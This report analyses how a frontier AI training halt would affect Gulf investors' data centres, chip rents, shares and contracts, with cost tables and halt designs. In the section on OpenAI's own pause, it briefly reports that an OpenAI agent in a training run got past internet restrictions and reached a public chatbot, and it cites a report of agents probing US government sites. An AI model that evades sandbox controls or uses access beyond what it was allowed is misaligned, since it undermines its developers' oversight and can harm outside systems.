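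The closest test so far came on 14 September 2026, when leaders of AI companies publicly supported slowing development. Nvidia closed down 3.3%, AMD fell 4%, and the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk fell about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it.

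The falls were modest because no government had acted. If investors believed a halt would halve Nvidia's value, a 3.3% drop would mean they thought a halt only about seven percentage points more likely than before. Ordinary business news can move the share price more. Nvidia fell nearly 8% on 4 December after the report about OpenAI's revenue and another about a possible delay to one of its own filings, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). An analyst measuring the effect of a halt from share prices alone would have to separate it from falls like this one.

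The September reaction is also only partial evidence of the Gulf's exposure. Anthropic had not yet listed, and OpenAI still has not, so no public share price showed how investors expected a slowdown to affect a company that mainly develops models. Such companies would lose future products but could save billions on training, which could raise profits for a while if every competitor had to stop at the same time.

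A data centre would lose value more slowly than listed shares, but its owner could not sell it quickly, because few investors would buy a 200 MW training site during a halt. MGX's listed shares would show a loss first, but it could sell them within weeks once the lock-ups ended. Its minimum holding in Anthropic equals about a quarter of the 857 million shares that traded on the busy first day, so a quick sale would push the price down further.

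### What a minority stake buys

Besides financial returns, Gulf investors want access to models, data centres at home and some influence over the companies. Public evidence is mixed on whether a minority stake brings any of these additional benefits.

MGX's record with OpenAI is the best evidence that owning shares in AI companies helps bring data centres to the Gulf. MGX joined the American Stargate venture in January 2025, and OpenAI launched Stargate UAE four months later. But the UAE also offered land and power, as well as money for American sites, and it was probably going to buy the chips. Both governments supported the project too. The shares may have helped to build the relationship, but OpenAI had good reasons to build in the UAE without them.

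xAI and Humain announced a 500 MW data centre in Saudi Arabia in November 2025, three months before Humain invested in xAI. The investment therefore cannot have prompted the announcement, though it may have been part of the deal. In France, MGX is helping to pay for the data centres, and Mistral gets priority access to them.

Access to models is weak evidence, since OpenAI sells its models to governments and companies that own none of its shares. The November agreements and the funding came four days apart, which suggests the two sides discussed them together. Yet Abu Dhabi gave this work to OpenAI, its future tenant, although its most profitable known stake is in Anthropic, so practical ties seem to matter more than share ownership.

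There is little evidence that these stakes give Gulf investors influence over the companies. MGX's minimum holding is about 1.5% of Anthropic's existing shares, too little to decide a vote. Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, but after xAI merged with SpaceX, Humain's stake was probably about 0.25% of SpaceX. Published accounts of these investments do not mention board seats for the Gulf investors, whereas Microsoft obtained a board seat and audit rights at G42. An investor can win such terms when the company needs something few others can offer, but Anthropic had many other willing investors.

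This makes it unlikely that the Gulf states could use their shares to stop an American developer from accepting a halt. They could have more influence as a source of new investment, especially over OpenAI, which is still trying to raise money.

### Pledges to the United States and money paid

In March 2025 the White House announced a ten-year, $1.4 trillion pledge from the UAE to the United States. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion that May, and in November the Crown Prince raised the figure to almost $1 trillion. These sums are far larger than any known payments for AI.

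To meet its pledge, the UAE would have to invest $140 billion a year, about a quarter of its GDP and almost as much as its government's annual revenue. MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year worldwide, which would supply at most $100 billion in ten years, or 7% of the pledge. MGX's entire first fund, the full price of Aligned and the extra $5 billion for its expansion add up to $94 billion, also about 7%. That total overstates the UAE's contribution because it includes borrowed money, other investors' shares and companies outside the United States, and it may count some money twice.

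The UAE may still be keeping its promise through other spending. Abu Dhabi's older funds invest heavily in American shares and property, and its companies invest in energy and industry. Neither Gulf government has published a full account of what it has paid or what it counts towards its promise. American pressure on the UAE before the chip approvals of November 2025 suggests that officials in Washington thought the money was arriving too slowly.

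The Saudi pledge is even harder to match to actual spending. It is larger than PIF's total assets, and Humain's investment in xAI is about 0.3% of it. The original $600 billion pledge included purchases of American goods, including $142 billion of weapons, so a large part of it was not meant as investment.

A training halt would not strand money that the two states have pledged but not yet spent. Since the pledges are not limited to AI, the states could redirect it to American factories, energy or government bonds and still claim to have kept their word.

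## What different kinds of halt would stop

Whether a Gulf data centre would sit idle during a training halt depends mainly on what the halt forbids. Most halts that AI companies have tried or researchers have proposed fit one of four designs.

| Design | What stops | How long | Who must agree | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop by one company (OpenAI, September 2026) | Training and testing of its best models, and some internal inference | 6 to 11 days | The company | The company |
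| Coordinated stop (Anthropic's option of June 2026) | Frontier development, with no level set | Temporary, with no length set | Leading developers in several countries | Developers check each other, by methods that do not exist yet |
| Treaty with compute thresholds (Scher and colleagues' draft) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some research | Possibly decades | The US and China, then other states | Inspectors on site and national intelligence services |
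| Cap on chips or computing | New chips, or the total computing a model may use | Not set | Countries that make advanced chips | Factory quotas, registers and reports from the chips |

### OpenAI stops its own training

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. It later extended the stop to all training and evaluation of its most capable models and to "inference with tool-use", in which a model operates other software, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI announced the wider stop on 25 September, so most of its frontier training may have been paused for only six days.

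ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running during the training pause, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. The company said it would begin a new run with more safeguards rather than restart the affected one. That wastes the computing already used, so this kind of halt can slightly raise a developer's total demand for chips.

OpenAI announced an earlier, narrower stop in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week break in reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results) for the latest models meant for release. Afterwards, the company kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller runs and tests.

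OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Under the company's August procedures, staff must stop a run after an alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026).

None of this would worry a landlord much, because eleven days is 3% of a year and a tenant with a lease of several years has no reason to give up its chips over so short a halt. Competitors may not follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic considered a similar stop unnecessary in August, although 北京商报 reports that Anthropic suspended non-essential training after incidents of its own.

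Outsiders may also learn late that a halt has ended. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Developers stop together

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Anthropic expects that it would slow or stop if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an agreement would need several well-funded developers in more than one country, which in practice means Chinese companies as well as American ones.

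Anthropic also argues that a credible agreement must specify what triggers the stop, what ends it and who decides. It has not proposed answers or a compute threshold, so nobody can calculate how its proposal would affect a given data centre.

Verification is the main obstacle. Anthropic points out that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and that one that cheated could take the lead while others wait. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips. They think data centres with more than 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites a tenth of that size. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with a projected 253,000 H100 equivalents, would be easy to find, as would a 25 MW site with the same chips.

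Critics have questioned Anthropic's reasoning and its motives. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock-market listing only days earlier.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would share (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He would base them partly on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Pachocki expects major new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If he uses natural logarithms, a model at that level gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of about 50% on average.

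Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the right word a 25% chance. One treats the word as a single token and scores 1.39 per token. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a 50% chance and scores 0.69. Their predictions are equally good, but only the second model appears to have reached the limit. Developers could correct for this by measuring perplexity per word or per character.

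A limit on ability would also be harder for data-centre owners to plan around than a limit on compute. With better algorithms, a small cluster could train a model that reached the limit, while a much larger cluster training a less efficient model stayed below it. An owner in Abu Dhabi could therefore tell little from the size of a data centre about whether its tenant would have to stop.

OpenAI's chief executive and president went further on 30 November, calling for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). No government has adopted any of these proposals. Condon reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to share information on AI dangers, but that Trump then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

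### Thresholds, and how fast a Gulf site would reach them

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute bans new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Training that uses more than 10²² operations but falls below these limits needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

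*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the 2025 paper that proposes a "Pause Button", cites 10²⁵ operations as an example of an initial ceiling and 10²⁰ operations per second as an example limit on a cluster's speed, but it does not set a limit of its own.

The time a site needs to reach a threshold is the threshold divided by the site's working speed. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second. If training uses 40% of that, as assumed earlier, each H100 equivalent performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. In the table, the 25 MW and 200 MW sites use the chips projected for the first phase of Stargate UAE. The 1 GW site also has the newer chips projected for the later buildings.

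| | 25 MW | 200 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 32,000 | 253,000 | 2 million |
| Time to 10²² operations | 13 minutes | 100 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Time to 10²³ | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to 10²⁴ | 22 hours | 2.8 hours | 21 minutes |
| Time to 10²⁵ | 9 days | 28 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Faster than 10²⁰ operations per second? | No | Yes | Yes |

Even the smallest site would exceed the draft treaty's training limit within a day. A developer with 90 days could reach 10²⁴ operations with about 130 of Stargate UAE's Nvidia chips, which together draw about a quarter of a megawatt. Reaching 10²⁵ would take about 1,300 chips. Either limit would therefore end the renting of large Gulf clusters for general training. Tenants could still adapt old models, for example to a Gulf dialect or a ministry's paperwork, if they used fewer than 10²³ operations.

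Of the limits in the table, only the one on cluster speed would affect some sites and not others. A cluster of these chips would reach it at about 80 MW. A 25 MW site would be well below the limit, while each 100 MW building of Stargate UAE would exceed it. An owner could avoid the limit by dividing a campus into 75 MW clusters, unless regulators counted linked buildings together.

The draft treaty also regulates possession of the chips. Any cluster of chips with more than 16 H100 equivalents, or about six of the new Nvidia chips, would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips, but governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them into declared buildings.

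Three of the draft's terms would matter particularly in the UAE.

- Members may not spread chips over so many sites that inspectors cannot monitor them all, and the treaty's technical body can order them to consolidate. This conflicts with the reported plan to disperse the Abu Dhabi campus.
- Members should avoid keeping AI chips in the same buildings as unrelated computers. Many cloud data centres mix the two.
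- States outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips, so refusing to sign would put the UAE's inference business at risk as well as any training.

The treaty could also bring Gulf landlords some business. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger monitored buildings and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues expect this could require new data-centre space.

A fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. This would help developers who trained small models in the Gulf, unless the technical body used its power to lower the threshold.

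### Caps on chips would work in the opposite direction

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists production quotas for chips among its tools but does not propose a number. A quota would affect the Gulf very differently from a ban on training. It would make chips scarcer, so owners of data centres already running could charge more, as long as customers remained free to use them. In the earlier 1 GW example, a rise in rent from $3 to $4 per chip-hour nearly tripled the owner's profit.

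A halt to chip supplies would hurt owners of unbuilt data centres. Humain needs about 1.5 million chips to reach its 3 GW target for 2030, and a single 1 GW campus needs 100,000 a year just to replace those that reach the end of a five-year life. A freeze on new data centres would have a similar effect. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would become more valuable, and the 4 GW of the campus without confirmed tenants might never be built.

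A limit on inference would be worse for the Gulf than any of these rules. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023) proposes an international agency that would set limits on running AI models as well as training them, and could lower those limits as algorithms improved. These limits would remove the Gulf owners' main alternative to tenants that train models. The effect would depend on whether the agency limited the computing behind each model or the total that a data centre sold. Many small models could share a large data centre under a per-model limit, but not under a limit on the total.

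### How much compute a halt would free

Final training runs use less than half of the computing that developers put into creating models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. A minority of the $5 billion went to final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments and other training, much of which never led to a product.

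A ban on only very large training runs might free a small part of OpenAI's chips, while a ban that also ended experiments could free as much as 70%. The estimate is for one company two years ago. OpenAI's customers use far more computing now, so inference probably takes a larger share, but the current split is not public.

Research and inference are also becoming harder to tell apart. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into running the model to produce practice attempts. Developers also use finished models to do research. Anthropic reports that Claude agents spent 800 cumulative hours on a safety research problem, using about $18,000 of compute. An inspector who could see only that the chips were running a finished model would not know whether it was answering customers or helping to design a new model.

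Official descriptions of Stargate UAE emphasise serving nearby users, but OpenAI and G42 have not published how its capacity will be split between training and inference. The customer for 50 MW of Humain's capacity is unnamed. xAI, which plans 500 MW in Saudi Arabia, trains frontier models and also serves users. Stargate UAE therefore looks less exposed than the Saudi project, though this judgement rests on publicity material and the tenants' general business.

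### From idle chips to lower rents

If training stopped, developers would first look for another use for their chips. They could serve more customers, offer existing users longer answers, or rent the chips to other companies. Most of the largest training clusters are in the United States, so most of the freed chips would be there.

The chips freed by a halt add to the supply of compute for inference, and rents fall. Suppose inference uses half of all AI compute before the halt. A narrow halt frees a tenth of the total, which increases the supply for inference by 20%. A broad halt also ends research, which doubles the supply.

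The fall in rent depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. The table gives two cases, both starting from $3 per chip-hour. In the first, customers spend the same total as before, so the price must fall 17% for use to rise 20%. In the second, a 1% price cut raises use by about 2%.

| Customers' response | Rent after a narrow halt | Rent after a broad halt |
|---|---|---|
| Same total spending | $2.50 | $1.50 |
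| Strong growth in use | $2.74 | $2.12 |

The owner in the earlier 1 GW example needed $2.48 per chip-hour to break even. A narrow halt would leave that owner with little or no profit, and a broad one would cause a loss even if customers responded strongly. Owners would still keep their chips running, because electricity, staff and repairs cost only about 36 cents per chip-hour in that example. Low rents would therefore not reduce supply much until the chips wore out.

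Growing demand would gradually absorb the surplus. If demand at a given price rose by 50% a year and no new chips arrived, the surplus would last about five months after the narrow halt and 21 months after the broad one. But chips already on order would keep arriving and prolong it. Demand might also grow more slowly without better models to attract customers.

Gulf sites would have some advantages over American ones during this adjustment. Those built for inference would lose fewer tenants at first. Gulf sites are also closer to users in South Asia. Light in a cable needs at least 20 milliseconds to travel from Abu Dhabi to Mumbai and back, compared with about 130 from Washington, DC. The difference might be noticeable in a voice assistant, but not in a written answer that takes several seconds. Government offices and companies that must keep data in the country would have little reason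 to move.

Cheap energy would help less. Electricity costs the owner in the example about 20 cents per chip-hour, so an American competitor with 50% higher power prices would pay only 10 cents more. That could decide who survived if rents fell close to running costs, but it is a small difference at a rent of $2.

The Gulf's greatest disadvantage is that American companies go there partly because power and building sites are hard to find quickly at home. A halt would leave those companies with spare capacity in the United States. A company with half-empty buildings in Texas would have little reason to sign a new lease in Abu Dhabi, even at a slightly lower price. Existing contracts would delay the loss of demand, but they do not cover the campus's unlet 4 GW.

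### A short halt delays orders, an open-ended one cancels buildings

A data centre that takes two years to build is exposed only to conditions after it opens. An owner who is sure that a six-month halt will end on time can keep building and order the chips a little later, which may save money because chips keep improving. An owner whose chips are already running loses more, because six months is a tenth of a chip's five-year life.

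Suppose the owner of a planned 1 GW site expects to charge a rent of $3 per chip-hour if the halt has ended by opening day, or $1.50 if a broad halt is still in force, and expects that rent to last for the life of the chips. With a break-even rent of $2.48, the site is worth building only if the owner sees at least a 65% chance that the halt will end by opening day. Under a narrow halt with a rent of $2.50, the owner would at least break even however long the halt lasted.

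The halt's official length therefore matters less than how long investors expect it to last. They might keep building under a ten-year treaty that they expect to collapse within a year, or cancel projects under a six-month halt that they expect governments to renew.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is close to the open-ended extreme. The halt would last until conditions such as a years-long record of success in making AI safe were met, which could take decades. Both the United States and China would have to agree to loosen the rules, but the head of the technical body could tighten them at once for 30 days in a security emergency. An owner would therefore be more likely to see the rules tighten suddenly than loosen quickly.

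Pachocki's common limits would also have no fixed end date, because developers would have to reach a concrete safety milestone before going further. One of his examples is a better way to monitor AI than reading a model's written reasoning. Investors could at least track progress toward such a milestone, but they could not say when developers would reach it.

A verified halt would probably give owners some warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into the chips would take two to five years to develop. Governments that wanted to act sooner could send inspectors to the data centres instead, and owners might then have only until the negotiations ended to prepare.

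### Bills before the US Congress

A halt could also reach the Gulf through American law, without a treaty. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of 4 December 2026, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would limit training least.
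- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A company could still train during the wait, so its demand for training chips might hold up while its income from new products came later.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. This comes closest to a training halt. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

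A company that needed approval to release a model to Americans would need it whether it trained the model in Texas or Abu Dhabi. A limit on development would apply in Abu Dhabi only if Congress extended it to American companies' work abroad. Even then, Humain and Chinese developers would be free to continue. Chinese competition would make such a law harder to pass and investors less confident that it would last.

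## How much value a halt would destroy, and who would bear it

A narrow two-year halt would cause losses of roughly $10 billion to $12 billion on assets that the two states' companies and funds have already bought or ordered. A broad five-year halt would cause losses of $24 billion to $42 billion on the same assets. Shares in AI companies would account for most of the loss, unless G42 has already ordered chips for the whole of Stargate UAE. Tenants, lenders and outside investors would bear part of the loss.

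These totals cover three kinds of asset: data centres with chips in them, other buildings and grid connections, and shares. They are rough, and the assumptions behind each kind matter more than the totals.

### A formula for lost rent

A halt can reduce a data centre's rent by leaving some chips idle and by lowering the price of the rest:

R' = R × (1 − t(1 − r)) × (1 − p)

R is the yearly rent before the halt, and R' is the yearly rent during it. The share of capacity used for forbidden training is t, the part of that share that the owner re-lets for inference is r, and the fall in price is p.

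If training tenants leave 40 MW of a 100 MW site (t = 0.4) and the owner re-lets 20 MW of that (r = 0.5), 80 MW still earn rent. With prices 20% lower across the site (p = 0.2), it brings in 64% of its former rent.

The table applies the formula to the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. On the earlier assumptions, the site would earn $1.84 billion a year in rent and make $1.6 billion in profit over five years. Lost rent first eliminates that profit, which is a forgone gain. Any further loss is stranded money, because the owner no longer recovers what it spent. The mild, middle and severe cases are illustrative, while the narrow and broad halts use evidence where it exists.

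| Case | t | r | p | Fall in rent | Lost in two years ($bn) | Lost in five years ($bn) | Stranded after five years ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 36% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Severe | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 76% | 2.8 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Narrow halt | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 15% | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Broad halt | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 46% | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

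A two-year halt would strand a large sum, about $1.2 billion, only in the severe case. In the middle case, the owner would lose most of five years' profit but could still recover its costs. An owner with large loans would do worse than these estimates show, because they leave out interest.

The best evidence on t, training's share of compute spending, comes from the developers' spending. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year, which would make t about 0.6.

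More recent figures for Anthropic give a higher research share, 80%. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the company's share prospectus that it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. But the company also says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, and these figures give only about $1.35, so the categories probably don't match.

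All these shares include research that a narrow halt would allow. Final training runs accounted for only a small part of research spending at the three companies Epoch AI compared, which is why t is 0.1 for the narrow halt. A site that mostly serves users, as Stargate UAE might, could have a lower t than its tenant's average under either halt.

There is less evidence on r. SpaceX has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so one developer's training cluster can be useful to another. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* finds that much of the world's AI compute serves customers other than the leading developers. But SpaceX made its deals during a shortage of computing capacity. In a halt, Anthropic and Google would have idle training chips of their own, and G42 could offer its space only to approved cloud companies. The value of 0.8 is a guess that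 allows for these difficulties.

For each halt, p is the midpoint of the price falls calculated earlier from the amount of compute that halt would free. Prices can also fall a long way without a halt. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to the low $2s in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

The severe case is hard to reconcile with a working market. Three-quarters of the former training chips would stay idle even though the rental price had fallen by 40%, to $1.80 an hour. That price is still far above running costs, so owners would cut it further before switching chips off. The severe case is more likely if inspectors seal the clusters or export rules exclude most possible tenants.

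### Chips age quickly, and buildings do not

A chip earns more when it is new, so a two-year halt destroys more value early in the chip's life than late. If rent falls by 25% a year, roughly as the H100's did, the first two years of a five-year life bring in 57% of the chip's lifetime income and the last two bring in 24%, compared with 40% for any two years if rent were steady. A halt in early 2027 would therefore come at the worst time for the owner of Stargate UAE's first chips, which would still be new.

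A halt might also lengthen a chip's useful life. Existing models would still fit in the memory of existing chips, and chip makers with fewer orders might release new generations more slowly. In the middle case, a two-year halt would cost the owner about 72% of one year's normal rent. A sixth year of work would recover this loss and cover that year's running costs if the chip could still earn about 84% of its normal rent.

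Six-year-old chips are unlikely to stay in demand under a halt that covers only training, because cheaper inference would still be worth pursuing. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Such improvements make older chips less competitive and do not depend on training a new frontier model. Only a halt that also capped chip production would be likely to keep chips that old in demand.

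Buildings and power equipment are much safer. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) compares data centres with aircraft, whose frames outlast several generations of engines and electronics. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of owning a 1 GW data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compared with 79% in the earlier example. That example may therefore overstate how much of an owner's money is in short-lived equipment.

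Humain's state loans finance both kinds of asset: up to $293 million for chips and up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

Humain's grid loan, Khazna's loan and the first building at Oxagon bring the money committed to buildings and connections outside Stargate UAE to about $4 billion. If all of these buildings and connections stood unused for two years of a 20-year life, the loss would be $0.4 billion. If they stood unused for five years, it would be $1 billion.

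### One investor's model of share prices

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of how a halt would affect share prices. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how strongly people would oppose a halt.

In his scenario, an international agency drastically limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The limits apply to data centres above a threshold set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI improves at a fifth of the speed it otherwise would. Cheaper compute encourages more inference, which offsets some of the loss. After the two years, moderate regulation keeps progress at half its unregulated speed.

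The table applies his results to a $10 billion holding in each kind of company.

| Kind of company | Immediate fall | Left of $10bn | Left after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 69% | $3.1bn | $3.6bn |
| Chip makers | 56% | $4.4bn | $5.1bn |
| Companies selling AI applications | 44% | $5.6bn | $6.6bn |
| Hyperscalers | 34% | $6.6bn | $7.6bn |

The length of the halt makes little difference in his model. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 27.5% for a one-year halt, 27.8% for two years and 29.6% for four. The falls are similar because investors in the model look ahead to 2040, and the slower progress after the halt compounds. By 2040, AI revenue in the model is $26 trillion a year with the halt and $201 trillion without it. Much of the fall is therefore a response to years of regulation after the halt, and an investor who expected development to resume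 at full speed would have less reason to sell.

Two other assumptions affect the estimate more. When McCluskey varies how much of the economy's growth depends on AI and how much of AI's value depends on new training, the fall in the index ranges from 19% to 36%.

One person built the model, and he calls some of its assumptions "fairly arbitrary". It also puzzlingly implies that AI companies would lose $840 trillion, when all the shares in the model are worth $72 trillion before the halt. The percentages are usable as a scenario but not as a forecast.

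MGX's known stake in Anthropic was worth about $25 billion on 4 December 2026, and a 69% fall would reduce it by $17 billion. Humain's SpaceX shares, worth an estimated $4.2 billion when SpaceX listed, would lose $1.4 billion if they fell by the same percentage as a hyperscaler's. The loss could be larger because SpaceX also develops frontier models, or smaller because it also has rocket and satellite businesses.

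Most of this loss would be paper gains rather than money MGX had invested. Judging by Anthropic's valuations, MGX paid the equivalent of about $21 a share in February and $53 in May, then $83 at the listing in November. A 69% fall from the price on 4 December would leave the shares at about $37, so MGX would still have a gain on its February purchase but a loss on the later two.

Shares and rents also depend on different features of a halt. A ban on only final training runs would free few chips, so rents would barely change, but it would prevent every new frontier model above the threshold. Developers' shares could fall by half while their data centres stayed nearly full. A Gulf investor with both shares and data centres would lose mainly on the shares in a narrow halt like this, and on both in a broad one.

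### The total

The lower figures in the table cover 225 MW of chips, made up of the first phase of Stargate UAE and the 25 MW in Humain's loan. The higher figures apply if G42 has placed firm orders for the rest of the 1 GW cluster and Humain has done the same for its 84 MW with Nvidia. For the broad halt, the shares fall as far as in McCluskey's model. This report assumes they fall half as far in the narrow halt.

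| Layer ($bn) | Narrow halt, two years | Broad halt, five years |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres with chips | 0.6 to 2.9 | 4.8 to 22.9 |
| Other buildings and grid connections | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| MGX's known Anthropic shares and Humain's SpaceX shares | 9.3 | 18.6 |
| Total | 10 to 12 | 24 to 42 |
| Data-centre and grid money stranded | About 0 | 3 to 15 |

The largest omission is MGX's stake in OpenAI, whose size is not public. Every $10 billion of OpenAI shares that MGX holds would add $6.9 billion to the loss in the broad halt. MGX's stakes in Aligned and in other data centres abroad are also missing.

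A halt could also forgo gains on projects not yet built. The 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus without confirmed tenants and Humain's 3 GW target would together cost about $280 billion at the earlier example's prices. They would earn $11 billion a year, a return of 4%. If the funds could earn 4% elsewhere, cancelling all 7 GW would cost them nothing. If chip rents rose to $4 an hour, the same sites would earn about $33 billion a year, and cancelling them would cost the funds over $20 billion a year even if they earned 4% on the money elsewhere.

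### What data-centre contracts say about a halt

The contract between owner and tenant determines who takes the first loss. The terms between G42 and OpenAI are secret, and Humain has not named its largest known customer. The closest public examples come from CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. OpenAI has signed contracts with it worth up to $22.4 billion, including a $6.5 billion expansion that CoreWeave (2025) said would power the training of OpenAI's next models.

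The published terms of CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, cover government action but do not let OpenAI end the contract early simply because it no longer needs the chips.

- If a regulator with authority over CoreWeave orders it to suspend the service, OpenAI pays nothing for the suspended period, unless OpenAI's own breach of the contract was the cause.
- The force majeure clause, which excuses a company when an outside event prevents it from doing its part, covers "government actions or restrictions". If such an event interrupts the service for 30 days in a row, OpenAI may cancel the order and recover any fees it has prepaid.

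Both provisions mainly cover cases where CoreWeave cannot deliver the service. If a law only banned OpenAI from training, CoreWeave could still provide the chips, so OpenAI would probably have to keep paying. If the law required CoreWeave to switch the cluster off, CoreWeave would lose the rent. The cost of stopping the same training run could therefore fall on either company, depending on what the treaty prohibits.

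OpenAI might argue that a ban on training is a government restriction that entitles it to cancel. But the clause describes the events it covers as unforeseeable, and it would be hard to argue that a halt was unforeseeable if companies and legislators had discussed it for years.

Some long contracts contain a change-of-law clause, which may let the companies renegotiate the price, pass on extra costs or end the contract if new legislation makes a service illegal or more expensive. The main text of CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI has no separate clause of this kind, though the order forms that set prices are confidential. For a data centre in Abu Dhabi, such a clause would have to specify which laws it covers, since a halt could come from the UAE, the United States or a treaty.

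A tenant that stops paying remains liable for its fees. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, if CoreWeave ends a contract for non-payment, the customer owes all the remaining fees, less whatever CoreWeave earns by re-letting or selling the servers. If a tenant owes $5 billion and the owner re-lets half of the capacity at a price 20% lower, the owner recovers $2 billion and the tenant still owes $3 billion.

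### Who would lose after the tenant

A take-or-pay contract protects an owner only while the tenant can pay. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and owes much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. Anthropic has to pay most of the difference from future revenue, and many of its customers can leave at short notice. These commitments would also limit how much a developer could save by not training.

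Contracts also expire, after which the owner bears the loss. Suppose OpenAI had a three-year take-or-pay lease on all 200 MW of Stargate UAE's first phase, and a broad halt began after one year and outlasted the chips' remaining four years of life. OpenAI would pay full rent for two more years. The owner would then lose 46% of the rent for the chips' last two years, or $1.7 billion. Without the lease, it would have lost $3.4 billion over the four years.

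An owner that has borrowed takes losses before its lenders do. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion in August 2026 to cover 70% of the cost of the chips, and it guaranteed repayment (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*). The loan runs for about five years, but the customer contracts backing it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*).

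If the owner of the 200 MW site had borrowed on the same terms, it would have put in $1.8 billion of the $6 billion for chips and borrowed the other $4.2 billion. With equal repayments, it would still owe about $1.7 billion when the three-year lease ended. The reduced rent would bring in a little under $1.6 billion after running costs over the remaining two years. The owner would have to cover the shortfall, plus interest, from other income. If it could not, the lenders would take a small loss, which could be large if the tenant had failed earlier.

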